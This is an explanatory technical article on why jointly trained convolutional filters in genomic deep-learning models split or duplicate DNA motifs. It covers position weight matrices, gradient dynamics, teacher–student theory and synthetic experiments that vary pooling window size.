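# Fragmented and duplicated motifs in jointly trained convolutional filters

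## What is a motif, and why are convolutional filters read as motifs?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that slides many small pattern detectors, called filters, along its input and makes a prediction from how well each one matches. Training sets the numbers that define each filter. In genomics, researchers train these networks to predict from a stretch of DNA whether a particular protein binds there, or whether the stretch is accessible to proteins in a particular type of cell. They often then inspect the filters to learn which DNA patterns the predictions depend on, and they usually interpret each filter as one motif, a short pattern that recurs in the genome with some variation. This interpretation often fails because training all the filters together can split a motif across several filters or produce several near-copies of it, so a single filter may show a fragment,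 a duplicate or nothing recognisable.

### Motifs and position weight matrices

DNA is a string written in four chemical letters: A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help turn genes on and off by attaching to short sites in that string. Each one binds some sequences more readily than others and rarely requires one exact spelling. For instance, the protein complex AP-1 has the motif TGASTCA, where S means C or G. CTCF, a protein that shapes how the genome folds, has a much longer site of 19 letters.

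A position weight matrix (PWM) records this kind of loose preference as a table, with a row for each letter and a column for each position. Suppose a protein binds a three-letter site and biologists have collected eight examples of it. At the first position they find T four times, C twice, and A and G once each, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The usual score for a letter is the base-2 logarithm of its probability divided by its background probability, which is 0.25 if all four letters are equally common. So T scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1, C scores 0, and A and G score −1. With similar counts at the other two positions, the whole table might be:

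| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| G | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 1 | −1 | −1 |

To scan a sequence, we place the table over each three-letter window and add the entries for the letters underneath. The sequence CTGACA has four windows, CTG, TGA, GAC and ACA, which score −1, 3, −2 and −1. TGA has the highest score, so it is the likely binding site. Because the scores are base-2 logarithms, a score of 3 means TGA is 2³ = 8 times as probable in a binding site as in random DNA.

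### A filter computes the same sum

A network needs numbers as input, so programmers convert the letters by one-hot encoding: each letter becomes a column of four numbers, with a 1 in the row for that letter and zeros elsewhere. A filter is a table of weights of the same height and a fixed width. Villié, Veber and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks beyond explainability*, describe its operation as a dot product with successive windows of the input, which means multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results. For a filter of width *k* with weights *w*, the score of the window that starts at position *u* of the encoded sequence *x* is

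$$S(u)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{a\in\{A,C,G,T\}} w_{a,j}\,x_{a,\,u+j-1}$$

If the table above is the filter and TGA is the window, nine of the twelve products are zero. The remaining three are the weights for T, G and A, which add up to 3, as in the PWM scan. This is why *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) could describe training a first convolutional layer on DNA as optimising a set of PWMs.

There is one apparent difference. The entries of a PWM come from probabilities, while a filter's weights can be any numbers at all. But a little algebra removes it. Given any weights, and background probabilities $b_a$, define

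$$p_{a,j}=\frac{b_a\,2^{\,w_{a,j}}}{Z_j},\qquad Z_j=\sum_{a} b_a\,2^{\,w_{a,j}}$$

Each column of *p* now sums to 1, so *p* is a table of letter probabilities. Its log-odds score for letter $a$ in column $j$ is $w_{a,j}-\log_2 Z_j$, where $\log_2 Z_j$ is the same for all four letters. Every window's PWM score therefore equals its filter score minus the same constant, $\sum_j \log_2 Z_j$, so the two scores rank all windows identically.

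This equivalence holds for any weights, including the random ones a filter has before training, so it supports reading filters as motifs less than it may appear to. Every filter has the form of a PWM, but whether that PWM describes something a protein binds is an empirical question.

### From filter scores to a prediction

After the scan, most of these networks apply an activation function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative scores with zero. The profile −1, 3, −2, −1 becomes 0, 3, 0, 0. Max-pooling then divides the profile into windows and keeps only the highest score in each. With windows of two positions, the example shrinks to 3, 0. Pooling reduces computation and makes the prediction less sensitive to small shifts of the sequence, but it discards the exact position of each score. In the example, the 3 could have come from either position in its window.

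A second convolutional layer slides its own filters over these pooled scores. It can detect when high scores from two filters lie close together, which may indicate two neighboring motifs or two halves of the same motif. Further convolutional layers do the same over longer stretches of DNA, and the final layers combine the results into a prediction. Basset, the network Kelley and colleagues built, had 300 filters in its first layer, two more convolutional layers, and two fully connected layers (in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer). It predicted accessibility in 164 cell types from 600 letters of DNA.

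In joint training, all these weights start at small random values and change together. The network makes predictions for a small batch of sequences, and a loss function measures how far they fall from the experimental results. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each weight. Training then adjusts every weight in every layer slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Kelley and colleagues stopped when twelve passes through the data had brought no improvement on sequences held out from training. The loss measures only prediction error, so it does not reward a filter for holding a complete motif or penalise two filters for holding the same one.

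### Turning a filter into a logo

Every filter translates into a PWM, but the scale of a filter's weights is partly arbitrary. If we double a filter's weights (and the constant a network usually adds to its score) and halve the weights that use its output, a network with ReLU makes the same predictions, but the translated PWM becomes much sharper. Researchers therefore commonly find real sequences that the filter scores highly and summarise those instead of using the translated PWM directly.

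Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, set out a typical procedure. They scanned the filter across every sequence in the test set and noted its highest score in each. They dropped any sequence whose highest score was below 70% of the maximum the filter could possibly reach. From each remaining sequence they cut out the piece under the peak, as wide as the filter, and stacked the pieces into an alignment. Counting the letters in each column gave a table of probabilities, which they drew as a sequence logo: a row of stacked letters in which the height of each stack shows how much the position matters. If $p_{a,j}$ now stands for the share of letter *a* in column *j* of the alignment, the height of that column in bits is

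$$h_j=2-\sum_{a} p_{a,j}\,\log_2\frac{1}{p_{a,j}}$$

A column that always contains the same letter reaches 2 bits, and a column with all four letters in equal shares has height zero.

The cut-off varies from one group to another. Kelley and colleagues counted letters in the sequences that pushed a filter above half of its maximum. Li (2026), in *DeepGeSeq*, a current software library for genomic networks, used 90%. The choice changes the logo. The three-letter filter above has a maximum score of 3. Under the 70% rule a piece needs at least 2.1, and only TGA qualifies, so the logo shows TGA at the full 2 bits per position. Under the one-half rule CGA, TAA and TGG also qualify, each with a score of 2. If all four pieces are equally common in the DNA, each column has one letter at three quarters and another at one quarter, for a height of about 1.2 bits. The PWM that supplied the filter's weights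 carries only 0.25 bits per position. The effect is extreme here because the filter is so short (a filter 19 letters wide lets through far more variants), but the cut-off always accounts for some of the crispness of a crisp logo.

### Comparing the logo with known motifs

A program called Tomtom then compares the pattern with motifs that laboratories have measured in other experiments, which are stored in databases such as JASPAR and CIS-BP. Tomtom tries different alignments of the two tables and estimates the P-value, which is how often an unrelated motif would match as closely by chance. Multiplying the P-value by the number of motifs in the database gives the E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance. A related correction, the q-value, gives the expected share of false matches among those accepted. Koo and Eddy required an E-value below 0.1, and Kelley and colleagues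 required a q-value below 0.1.

An uncorrected P-value cut-off of 0.05 gives each filter about 50 chance matches in a database of 1,000 motifs. Li used that cut-off after retraining the Basset design on mouse data, and matched all 600 first-layer filters to known motifs in CIS-BP. Kelley and colleagues had matched only 45% of their 300 filters to the same database. The training data also differed, but the looser cut-off probably explains much of the gap.

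### Where the practice came from

Reading filters this way goes back to DeepBind, a 2015 convolutional network that predicted where proteins bind to DNA and RNA. *Enhancing the interpretability of transcription factor binding site prediction using attention mechanism* describes it as an early model that learned sequence motifs automatically in the filters of its convolutional layer. Basset followed in 2016 with open-source code, and other groups adopted its method of counting letters and running Tomtom. A network that predicted well and recovered the binding motifs of familiar proteins was attractive because its filters might also contain new motifs.

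The match rates were less impressive than the individual logos. By 2019 few studies had compared all their filters with a database, and Koo and Eddy noted that those few had found significant matches for less than half. Later counts vary widely. *DeepCAGE*, a network for chromatin accessibility, matched 48 of its 160 filters, or 30%. *Multimodal learning of noncoding variant effects using genome sequence and chromatin structure* reports matches for slightly more than half the filters in two networks: 164 to 167 of 320 in its own basic model and 169 of 320 in DanQ, another early network. Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, trained 1,000 networks on data from the insulin-producing tissue of the pancreas and could match an average of only 29 of 320 filters. These figures are hard to compare because the data,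 filter widths and cut-offs differ, but in every case many filters matched no known motif.

Even so, the practice has continued. *EPIPDLF*, which describes a model of the interactions between two kinds of regulatory DNA, treats close Tomtom matches as proof that the model's filters are biologically meaningful. In *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings*, Basnet and Cheng (2026) describe a model with 320 filters in its first layer and present its recovery of 160 JASPAR motifs as a sign that it is interpretable.

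### One filter, one motif

The procedure assumes that each filter learns one motif and each motif has one filter, though authors seldom state this. If this holds, a list of logos is a list of the patterns the network uses. Koo and Eddy call the belief that first-layer filters learn motifs a "common misconception" and cite twelve papers for it.

Basset provides a counterexample, because twelve of its 300 filters responded to CTCF, more than to any other protein. Kelley and colleagues found that each covered overlapping portions and variations of the 19-letter site. A fragment is a filter that holds only part of a true pattern, and a duplicate is one that repeats a pattern already present in another filter, perhaps shifted by a few letters or weaker. The CTCF filters included both, so someone who counted logos without recognising them could have reported twelve motifs instead of one. Fragments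 also help to explain the low match rates, since Kelley and colleagues saw many more filters that covered part of a known motif but did not reach significance in Tomtom.

Duplicates appear even in very easy problems. Li planted the motifs of four proteins in random DNA and trained a network with 20 filters to detect them. Three of the motifs could each be read from a single filter, but two filters each held the fourth, the motif of the protein CEBPB, and both contributed to its prediction. Villié and colleagues treat it as established that joint optimisation splits some real motifs across several filters and duplicates others.

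A filter may also blend several patterns, in which case neural network researchers call it polysemantic. For example, a three-letter filter might give a weight of 1 to both T and A at the first position, to G and C at the second, and to A and C at the third. It scores the unrelated sequences TGA and ACC equally high. But because a filter only adds up one weight from each column, it gives the same score to TCC, AGA and four other mixtures of the two. The logo shows two letters at half height in every column, so a reader cannot recover the two original patterns from it.

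Finally, some filters contain no motif. Some of these are still useful. Kelley and colleagues found filters that measured the general composition of the DNA, such as runs of A and T, or the pair CG, which cells can modify chemically. In the pancreas study, however, only 177 of the 320 filters, on average, had an output that varied from one input to another, so the other 143 could not have affected any prediction.

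The same study had 177 active filters and 29 matched ones, which leaves about 148 that were active but unidentified. Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues suggested that these might be new motifs missing from the databases. They could equally be fragments of known motifs, blends of motifs, or measures of sequence composition, and Tomtom can't distinguish these cases because it finds no significant match for any of them. No complete list of true motifs exists for DNA from living cells, so Koo and Eddy used synthetic sequences in which they had planted every motif themselves.

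## Why does training filters together split or copy a pattern?

Researchers can use planted motifs to count how often filters split or copy a pattern. Filters do this because of the arithmetic of training, and a network with a single layer of filters is enough to show why.

### Every filter learns from the same error

Suppose a network has *q* filters, keeps each filter's highest score in the sequence, and adds those scores up with weights. Its prediction for a sequence *x* is

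$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{q} a_i\,\varphi_i(x),\qquad \varphi_i(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\max_u S_i(u)\Big)$$

where $S_i(u)$ is the score of filter *i* at position *u* and $a_i$ is the filter's output weight. Villié and colleagues analyse a network of this form, apart from a different activation function. With *N* training sequences and labels $y_n$, the squared loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n^2,\qquad r_n=y_n-f(x_n)$$

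The quantity $r_n$ is the residual, the part of the label that the current prediction does not explain. Joint training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and for a step size *η* the chain rule gives

$$\Delta a_i=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n r_n\,\varphi_i(x_n),\qquad \Delta w_i=\frac{\eta}{N}\,a_i\sum_n r_n\,X_{i,n}$$

Here $w_i$ is the filter's table of weights, and $X_{i,n}$ is the one-hot table of the window where filter *i* scored highest in sequence *n* (or all zeros, if no window scored above zero). So each sequence contributes at most one window to each filter's update. When the output weight is positive, the update adds the window's letters to the filter if the network's prediction for that sequence was too low, and subtracts them if it was too high.

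Each filter's update depends on its own output weight and best window, but all filters share the same residual $r_n$. Once the filters together predict every label, every residual is zero, so updates stop and a filter that has learned only half a motif stays that way. With noisy labels, the residual never reaches zero, and learning stops when it no longer correlates with any filter's windows, even if the filters are incomplete.

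The same holds for the classification loss that most genomic networks use. If the network converts *f* into a probability *p* with the logistic function, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to *f* is $p-y$, so $y-p$ takes the place of the residual. In deeper networks, a chain of later weights replaces $a_i$, and the residual still multiplies all of it. Koo and Eddy argue that if deeper layers can build whole motifs from partial ones, the gradients go to zero while the first-layer filters still hold parts.

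### Two equal filters stay equal

If two filters have the same weights and the same output weight, they give every window the same score, so they select the same windows. They also share the residual, so they receive the same update at every step and remain identical however long training continues.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any smooth loss that stays the same when two units are swapped. It also proves a converse for gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Units that start out different never become identical in finite time, though they may keep getting closer for as long as training runs. Filters can therefore learn different things only because their random starting weights differ. It also follows that duplicates in a trained network will normally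 be near-copies, with small differences left over from their starting weights.

Training can duplicate a filter without harming the prediction, because two copies whose output weights add up to *a* compute the same function as one filter with output weight *a*. Şimşek and colleagues counted the families of exact solutions that arise when a network has more neurons than it needs. A network that needs three neurons and has four has 60 such families. In 24 of them the spare neuron has an output weight of zero, and in 36 it copies one of the others. The imbalance is greater in larger networks. If a network needs 12 neurons and has 13, there are six families with a copy for every one with a zero output weight. These counts assume a smooth activation function (ReLU adds more equivalent solutions), and they don't measure how often training reaches each kind of solution.

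### An eight-letter illustration

Fragments need a different argument, and an invented example makes it easiest to follow. Suppose the label depends on one motif, TTGCATCC. The network has two filters of width 8, each with output weight 1, and it reads both at the same position and adds their scores. It could store the motif in any of these ways:

- One filter has weight 1 on each of the eight correct letters, and the other is empty.
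- One filter has weight 1 on TTGC in its first four columns, and the other has weight 1 on ATCC in its last four.
- Both filters have weight ½ on all eight letters.

The full motif scores 8 in all three arrangements, as 8 + 0, 4 + 4 and 4 + 4. Every other window also gets the same total in each, because the two filters' weights add up to the same table and none is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The residuals are therefore identical, and no arrangement has a lower prediction error than another.

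These three are examples from a large family. The two filters can divide each letter's weight in any proportion, provided the two shares add up to 1. If each letter goes entirely to one filter, there are 2⁸ = 256 assignments. Two of them put the whole motif in a single filter, and the other 254 leave a fragment in each. In the pair of half-strength copies, the filters share every letter equally. Halving a ReLU neuron's input weights halves its output, so this split can shrink the input weights and leave the output weights unchanged. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of split as an extra freedom that ReLU networks have.

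Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which could in principle break the tie. Whether it does depends on the penalty:

| Arrangement | L1 on filter weights | L2 on filter weights, output weights fixed at 1 | L2 on filter and output weights, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole motif and empty filter | 8 | 8 | 2.83 |
| Two four-letter halves | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Two half-strength copies | 8 | 4 | 2.83 |

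An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights. The total is 8 throughout the family, so this penalty has no effect on the choice. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of ½ add only ½ in total, so an L2 penalty favours copies.

The last column needs one more step. Ordinary weight decay applies the L2 penalty to both layers, and a ReLU network can multiply a filter's weights by some number *c* and divide its output weight by *c* without changing any prediction. If the cost is half the sum of squares, the cheapest choice of *c* gives

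$$\min_{c>0}\;\tfrac12\Big(c^2\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{a^2}{c^2}\Big)=|a|\,\lVert w\rVert$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of the filter's summed squared weights. The whole motif costs √8 ≈ 2.83. Each half costs √4 = 2, so together they cost 4. Each copy costs √2, and the pair again comes to 2.83. By the triangle inequality this holds generally: dividing a filter into pieces that point in different directions always raises the total, and dividing it into weaker copies never does. Training does move towards the rescaled state. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, shows that under weight decay the gap between $a^2$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ shrinks exponentially, and at the cheapest *c* that gap is zero.

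Some penalties apply only to the output weights. Villié and colleagues use one in a model where each column of a filter must add up to 1, so filters cannot shrink. If there is only one motif to learn, two copies with output weights of ½ together incur half the penalty of a single filter with output weight 1. Overall, weight decay on both layers discourages fragments, several common penalties encourage duplicates, and none of the penalties considered here is lowest only for a single whole-motif filter. Penalties are usually small compared with the prediction error, so they affect which solution training favors only when the solutions' errors are nearly equal, as they are here.

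### Splitting is cheap only while position is visible

In the example, the network read both filters at the same position. Suppose it instead keeps each filter's highest score anywhere in 200 random bases, as in the formula for $\varphi_i$.

A particular four-letter word appears at a given position in a random sequence with probability 1/256. It has 197 possible starting positions, so it appears at least once in about 1 − (255/256)¹⁹⁷ ≈ 54% of sequences. TTGC and ATCC both appear in about 29%. The complete eight-letter word has 193 possible starting positions, with probability 1/65,536 at each, so it appears in about 0.3%. The two half-filters therefore give 29% of random sequences the top score of 8, about a hundred times as many as the whole-motif filter does.

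Those false alarms create a residual that repairs the fragments. For the filter that holds TTGC in its first four columns, the best window in a false alarm is TTGC followed by four arbitrary letters. The network predicted too much, so the update subtracts that window. In sequences with the real motif, the update adds the window, and the four letters after TTGC are ATCC far more often than expected by chance. The changes to TTGC partly cancel, but ATCC accumulates in the last four columns. The filter grows towards the whole motif for as long as the false alarms last.

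This repair can only add letters that lie inside the filter's window. If the filter had settled on ATCC in its *first* four columns, TTGC would lie just outside, to the left. To hold the whole motif, the filter would have to move everything it had learned four columns to the right, but a gradient step changes individual weights and has no operation for shifting them all together. A filter barely as wide as its motif can easily get stuck this way, with another filter supplying the missing part.

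Taking the maximum over a long stretch discards the motif's position within it, which discourages filters from splitting the motif but not from duplicating it. A half-strength copy scores highest in the same window as the full-strength filter, wherever that window is, so the maxima of two such copies still add up to the maximum of one full-strength filter in every sequence.

Most real networks fall between these extremes because they pool over short windows and then add a second convolutional layer. Koo and Eddy illustrate this with two filters that hold the fragments GTG and CAC, and three patterns to tell apart: CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC and GTG with three arbitrary letters between them. With pooling windows of three positions, second-layer filters can separate the patterns by the order and spacing of the two scores. With windows of 20 positions, all three look the same. Even short windows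 separate the patterns imperfectly, since CAC and GTG with a single letter between them could activate the detector for CACGTG. But if later layers can locate the fragments approximately, two fragments may serve the prediction about as well as a whole motif. Koo and Eddy tested this by varying the pooling window.

### The race from random starting weights

The argument so far concerns which arrangements can satisfy the loss. Which one a network actually reaches depends largely on its first few updates.

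Before training, the filters contain small random numbers and the predictions are all about equally wrong. Each filter still has a highest-scoring window in every sequence, but which window it is depends on chance. Background DNA looks the same in positive and negative sequences, so the background windows mostly cancel out in the average update. The remaining update comes from positive sequences in which the filter's highest-scoring window happened to contain part of the planted motif. A filter whose random weights slightly resemble a piece of the motif matches that piece more often, so training pushes it more consistently towards that piece, and it then matches the piece even more often.

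Yu, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Nonlinear Convolutional Neural Networks*, study a model in which each positive input contains two key patterns. They prove that if a randomly initialised filter with output weight +1 has a positive match with at least one of the patterns at the start, then with high probability it turns towards whichever one it matched better. They also trained a network on images assembled from handwritten digits, where positive images contained "12" and negative images "67", among other digits or noise. The network had 200 filters, each the size of one digit, and different filters learned different digits of the pair.

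The theorem relies on strict assumptions that the patterns are orthogonal, the windows do not overlap, and the output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1. In the digit test, a filter was too small to hold "12", so the network had to split it. The result supports the claim that the starting weights decide *which* part a filter takes, but it doesn't show that a filter with enough room will learn only part of a pattern.

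Filters can learn duplicate patterns even without joint training. Yu and colleagues used the loss $-y\,f(x)$, whose slope with respect to the prediction is always +1 or −1, however good the prediction is. Each filter therefore learns exactly as it would if the others did not exist, yet the network still produced duplicates. In a simpler test, where the digit "1" marked the positive images, most of the filters with positive output weights learned "1". Filters that learn independently from the same data will tend to find the same pattern, whereas a shared residual at least weakens the training signal for that pattern once earlier filters have learned it.

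With squared loss the filters do interact, and Wang's equations describe how. Take two ReLU neurons that already point in the same direction, and let $q_i=a_i\lVert w_i\rVert$ measure how much neuron *i* contributes. If the two layers are balanced, so that $a_i^2=\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, then

$$\frac{dq_i}{dt}=2\,q_i\,\rho(t)$$

where *ρ* measures how strongly the residual still correlates with the neurons' output. Both neurons have the same *ρ*, so both grow by the same percentage at every moment and their ratio never changes. If they start with contributions of 0.03 and 0.01 and the pattern needs a total of 1, they finish at 0.75 and 0.25. The slower neuron becomes a duplicate at a third of the strength. If it also pointed in a slightly worse direction, it would generally grow more slowly and fall further behind until the residual ran out.

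Sareen and colleagues prove that when several copies of a filter divide an output weight among them, the gradient on each copy's input weights is the original gradient multiplied by that copy's share of the output weight, so a copy with a tenth of the output weight receives a tenth of the original gradient.

In Wang's main experiment, the neurons could differ only in this kind of speed. Eight neurons learned a single target, starting in the same direction and contributing one eighth each. When all eight had the same relative scale of input and output weights, they turned towards the target together and ended as equal copies, each contributing an eighth of it. Wang then gave one neuron a large output weight and small input weights, and gave the other seven the reverse, without changing their initial contributions. The favoured neuron turned quickly, learned the target and removed the residual,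 while the other seven barely turned and their contributions faded to zero. Both networks ended with the same prediction function. Wang proves this outcome for normally distributed inputs, a starting direction within 60 degrees of the target, and a sufficiently large difference in scale.

The seven losing neurons kept their input weights but lost their output weights. A convolutional filter that lost in the same way would contribute nothing to any prediction, but it would still have a table of weights from which a researcher could draw a logo.

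Wang also trained eight neurons with different starting directions on two targets at once. When the two favoured neurons started near different targets, each learned the target it started near in all 20 runs. When the advantage was given to another such pair, that pair learned the features instead. When both favoured neurons started closer to the same target, other neurons sometimes kept part of the second feature.

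Koo and Eddy saw signs that filters compete to learn motifs in DNA. Their synthetic task had 12 motifs, and they increased the number of first-layer filters from 30 to 120 in a network whose pooling favoured whole motifs. The share of filters that matched a planted motif fell from 98% to about 89%, leaving about 14 of the 120 unmatched. Koo and Eddy's explanation is that other filters learned the motifs first and reduced the loss, so the unmatched filters had too little gradient to finish learning. The other 106 or so filters each matched one of the 12 motifs, an average of nearly nine per motif, so the surplus filters mostly became duplicates. Some motifs had more filters than others, although all were equally common in the data. Koo and Eddy attribute this to how easily random starting weights lead to each motif, so a motif with many filters is not necessarily important.

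### Too few neurons, just enough, and too many

More exact results come from a simplified problem called the teacher–student setting. A small network with fixed weights, the teacher, generates the labels, and a second network, the student, is trained to reproduce them. The teacher's neurons represent the planted motifs. A neuron here is like a filter as wide as the whole input, so it has only one window and no position information to lose. Most proofs also assume normally distributed inputs and teacher neurons at right angles to each other. DNA motifs rarely meet the right-angle condition because many share letters.

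When a student network has fewer neurons than its teacher, some blending is unavoidable. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* that, among arrangements that mix copies and averages, the best one has all but one of the student's neurons each copy a single teacher neuron, while the last averages the rest. With four student neurons and eight teacher neurons, three copy one each and the fourth averages the other five. When the student had less than about 46% as many neurons as the teacher, all 20 random starts ended this way. Above about 60%, every start ended with each student neuron roughly copying a different teacher neuron and no neuron averaging the rest. The proof covers a smooth S-shaped activation function, and simulations with ReLU gave similar but less exact results. In a network with too few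 filters, this would mean that most filters look clean and a few are uninterpretable mixtures.

Training can get trapped in a spurious local minimum even when the student has exactly as many neurons as the teacher. Such a minimum is a set of weights that no small change can improve, although a better solution exists elsewhere. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof that these minima exist for every size from 6 to 20 neurons. The paper also reports 1,000 runs of gradient descent at each size, in which 0.3% of runs got trapped with 6 neurons, 34.6% with 10, and 94% with 20.

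The trapped solutions show what a distributed representation looks like in numbers. In the six-neuron case, five student neurons nearly copied one teacher neuron each, with a weight of 0.99 on the right one. The sixth had a weight of −0.60 on the remaining teacher neuron, which it should have copied, and 0.22 on each of the other five. The five near-copies each had a weight of 0.31 on the missing pattern. All six weights on that pattern add up to about 0.94, close to the correct value of 1, even though no single neuron represents it. The network still predicted well, with a loss of 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for a network that always predicted the average. A researcher who checked only the accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that one of the six patterns had no neuron of its own.

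A few spare neurons remove most of these traps. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the failure rate at the largest size tested was 49% with one extra neuron, and no runs were trapped at any size up to 20 with two. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains this mathematically by showing that, for several infinite families of these minima, adding one or two neurons creates a direction in which the loss can fall. Other kinds of student may need more extra neurons. In an experiment by Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, students with five neurons matched a four-neuron teacher perfectly from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 neurons did so every time.

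So there are good reasons to use more filters than there are patterns, but doing so leads to duplication. Sareen and colleagues trained a student with three neurons on a teacher with two, until the error was practically zero. One student neuron copied a teacher neuron exactly. The other two both copied the remaining one, with output weights of 6.62 and 3.38 that added up to the teacher's 10. In a student with ten neurons, eight formed two groups, one for each teacher neuron, and the other two cancelled each other out. They had chosen an activation function for which every perfect solution consists of copies and cancelling neurons, so this experiment could produce duplicates but not fragments.

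Similar clusters form in convolutional networks trained on real images. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes a network with one convolutional layer, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset from very small starting weights. Its filters began in unrelated directions and ended up close to two opposite directions. In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018), most of the 3×3 filters in a max-pooling network trained on the same digits also lay close to one of a few cluster centres. A four-filter network that started from the four cluster centres of a large network did better than one that started from random weights. The extra filters had apparently helped the large network find good patterns, so training fewer filters is an unattractive way to prevent duplicates.

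Near-copies are not always redundant, however. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) finds that on many regression problems, training often leads to a state in which two neurons' input weights become almost equal while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss then falls so slowly that training appears to have finished. The two neurons' contributions nearly cancel, but their huge output weights amplify the small difference that remains, so together they compute something neither could alone. Two filters in this state would produce almost the same logo, but deleting one as a duplicate would ruin the prediction.

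## When do filters learn fragments, and when whole motifs?

Whether a filter learns a fragment or a whole motif depends mainly on how easily later layers can combine fragments. The best evidence comes from Koo and Eddy, who planted known motifs in synthetic DNA and varied the design of the network.

### The experiment

Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters, with all four letters equally likely, and planted one to five motif sites in each. The motifs, from the JASPAR database, belonged to 12 proteins. Proteins can bind either strand of DNA. Because A pairs with T and C pairs with G, a site on one strand appears on the other as its reverse complement (TTGC becomes GCAA), so they planted every motif in both orientations, using 24 tables for the 12 proteins. They drew the letters of each site at random from its table, so the sites varied as real ones do.

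The network had to predict, for each of the 12 proteins, whether a sequence contained that protein's motif. Koo and Eddy used 17,500 sequences for training, 2,500 to choose the best point in training, and 5,000 for testing. The labels were slightly noisy because they counted only the planted sites, and random DNA sometimes matches a motif.

The standard network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide, the length of the long CTCF site. Their output went through ReLU and max-pooling to 128 second-layer filters, each covering five neighbouring pooled positions, then through another round of max-pooling and a fully connected layer of 512 units to 12 outputs. Koo and Eddy varied the first pooling window from 1 position (no pooling) to 100 and adjusted the second to keep the product of the two sizes at 100, so every version passed the same number of values to the fully connected layer.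 They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, adjusting all the filters together each time.

### How pooling hides the order of fragments

Koo and Eddy expected the first pooling window to matter because of the example with two filters that hold CAC and GTG. Suppose both filters hold their fragment in the same columns. The GTG filter then scores highest three positions after the CAC filter in CACGTG, three positions before it in GTGCAC, and six positions after it in CACNNNGTG, where N is any letter.

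With pooling windows of three positions, these distances are exactly one window later, one window earlier and two windows later, wherever the pattern starts. A second-layer filter that covers three windows can therefore recognise each arrangement. CACNGTG is harder because its fragments are four positions apart. They fall one window apart in two of the three possible alignments, like CACGTG, and two windows apart in the third, like CACNNNGTG. Koo and Eddy point out that a network can resolve such cases by learning more letters in each filter or using extra filters.

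With windows of 20 positions, two scores three positions apart fall in the same window in 17 of 20 alignments, and two scores six positions apart do so in 14 of 20. All three patterns therefore usually produce the same pair of scores in a single window. A CAC and a GTG that were near each other by chance would usually do the same. The second layer can't recover the order or the spacing, so a first-layer filter has to hold more than one fragment to tell the patterns apart.

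Koo and Eddy call a large pooling window a bottleneck for spatial information. Any pattern that depends on the exact order of its letters has to be recognised before the bottleneck, since the layers after it receive only approximate positions.

### The effect of the pooling window

The results fit this prediction closely. Koo and Eddy counted a filter as matching if Tomtom found a significant similarity to one of the planted motifs. They measured prediction quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen sequence containing the motif above a randomly chosen sequence without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

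| First pooling window | AUROC | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.0% |

Each percentage covers 150 filters, 30 in each of five runs, so 0.7% is a single filter. The number of matching filters rose from 19 with a window of 4 positions to 146 with a window of 10. Koo and Eddy saw at most parts of motifs in the logos from the networks with small windows.

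Nearly every filter matched a planted motif in the network with a pooling window of 25, compared with almost none in the network without pooling, yet the two networks had almost the same AUROC. AUROC alone therefore could not show which network had readable filters.

Joint training produced either fragments or whole motifs, depending on the network's design, so it cannot by itself explain why filters learn fragments. Koo and Eddy did not train filters one at a time, so their results do not show whether sequential training would have produced whole motifs in the designs with small windows.

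These results may also explain the low match rates in earlier genomic networks. Koo and Eddy observe that such networks typically combine wide filters with small pooling windows, the combination that produced fragments here. With small windows, a network does not need to learn a whole motif in one filter, even when the filter is wide enough to hold it.

The match rate fell somewhat at the largest windows, which Koo and Eddy do not explain. A window of 100 leaves only two pooled scores per filter in each sequence, so a filter learns from at most two places in a sequence that may contain five planted sites. This could leave more filters unfinished when training ends.

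### Testing what makes the difference

In the main comparison, the sizes of the two pooling windows always multiplied to 100, so a larger first window meant a smaller second one. Koo and Eddy ran further tests to separate the effects of the two windows. They also varied the width of the filters in both layers.

| First-layer filter width | First pooling window | Second-layer filter width | AUROC | Filters matching a planted motif |
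|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 5 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 19 | 50, moving 2 positions at a time | 5 | 0.921 | 89.3% |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 0.969 | 74.7% |
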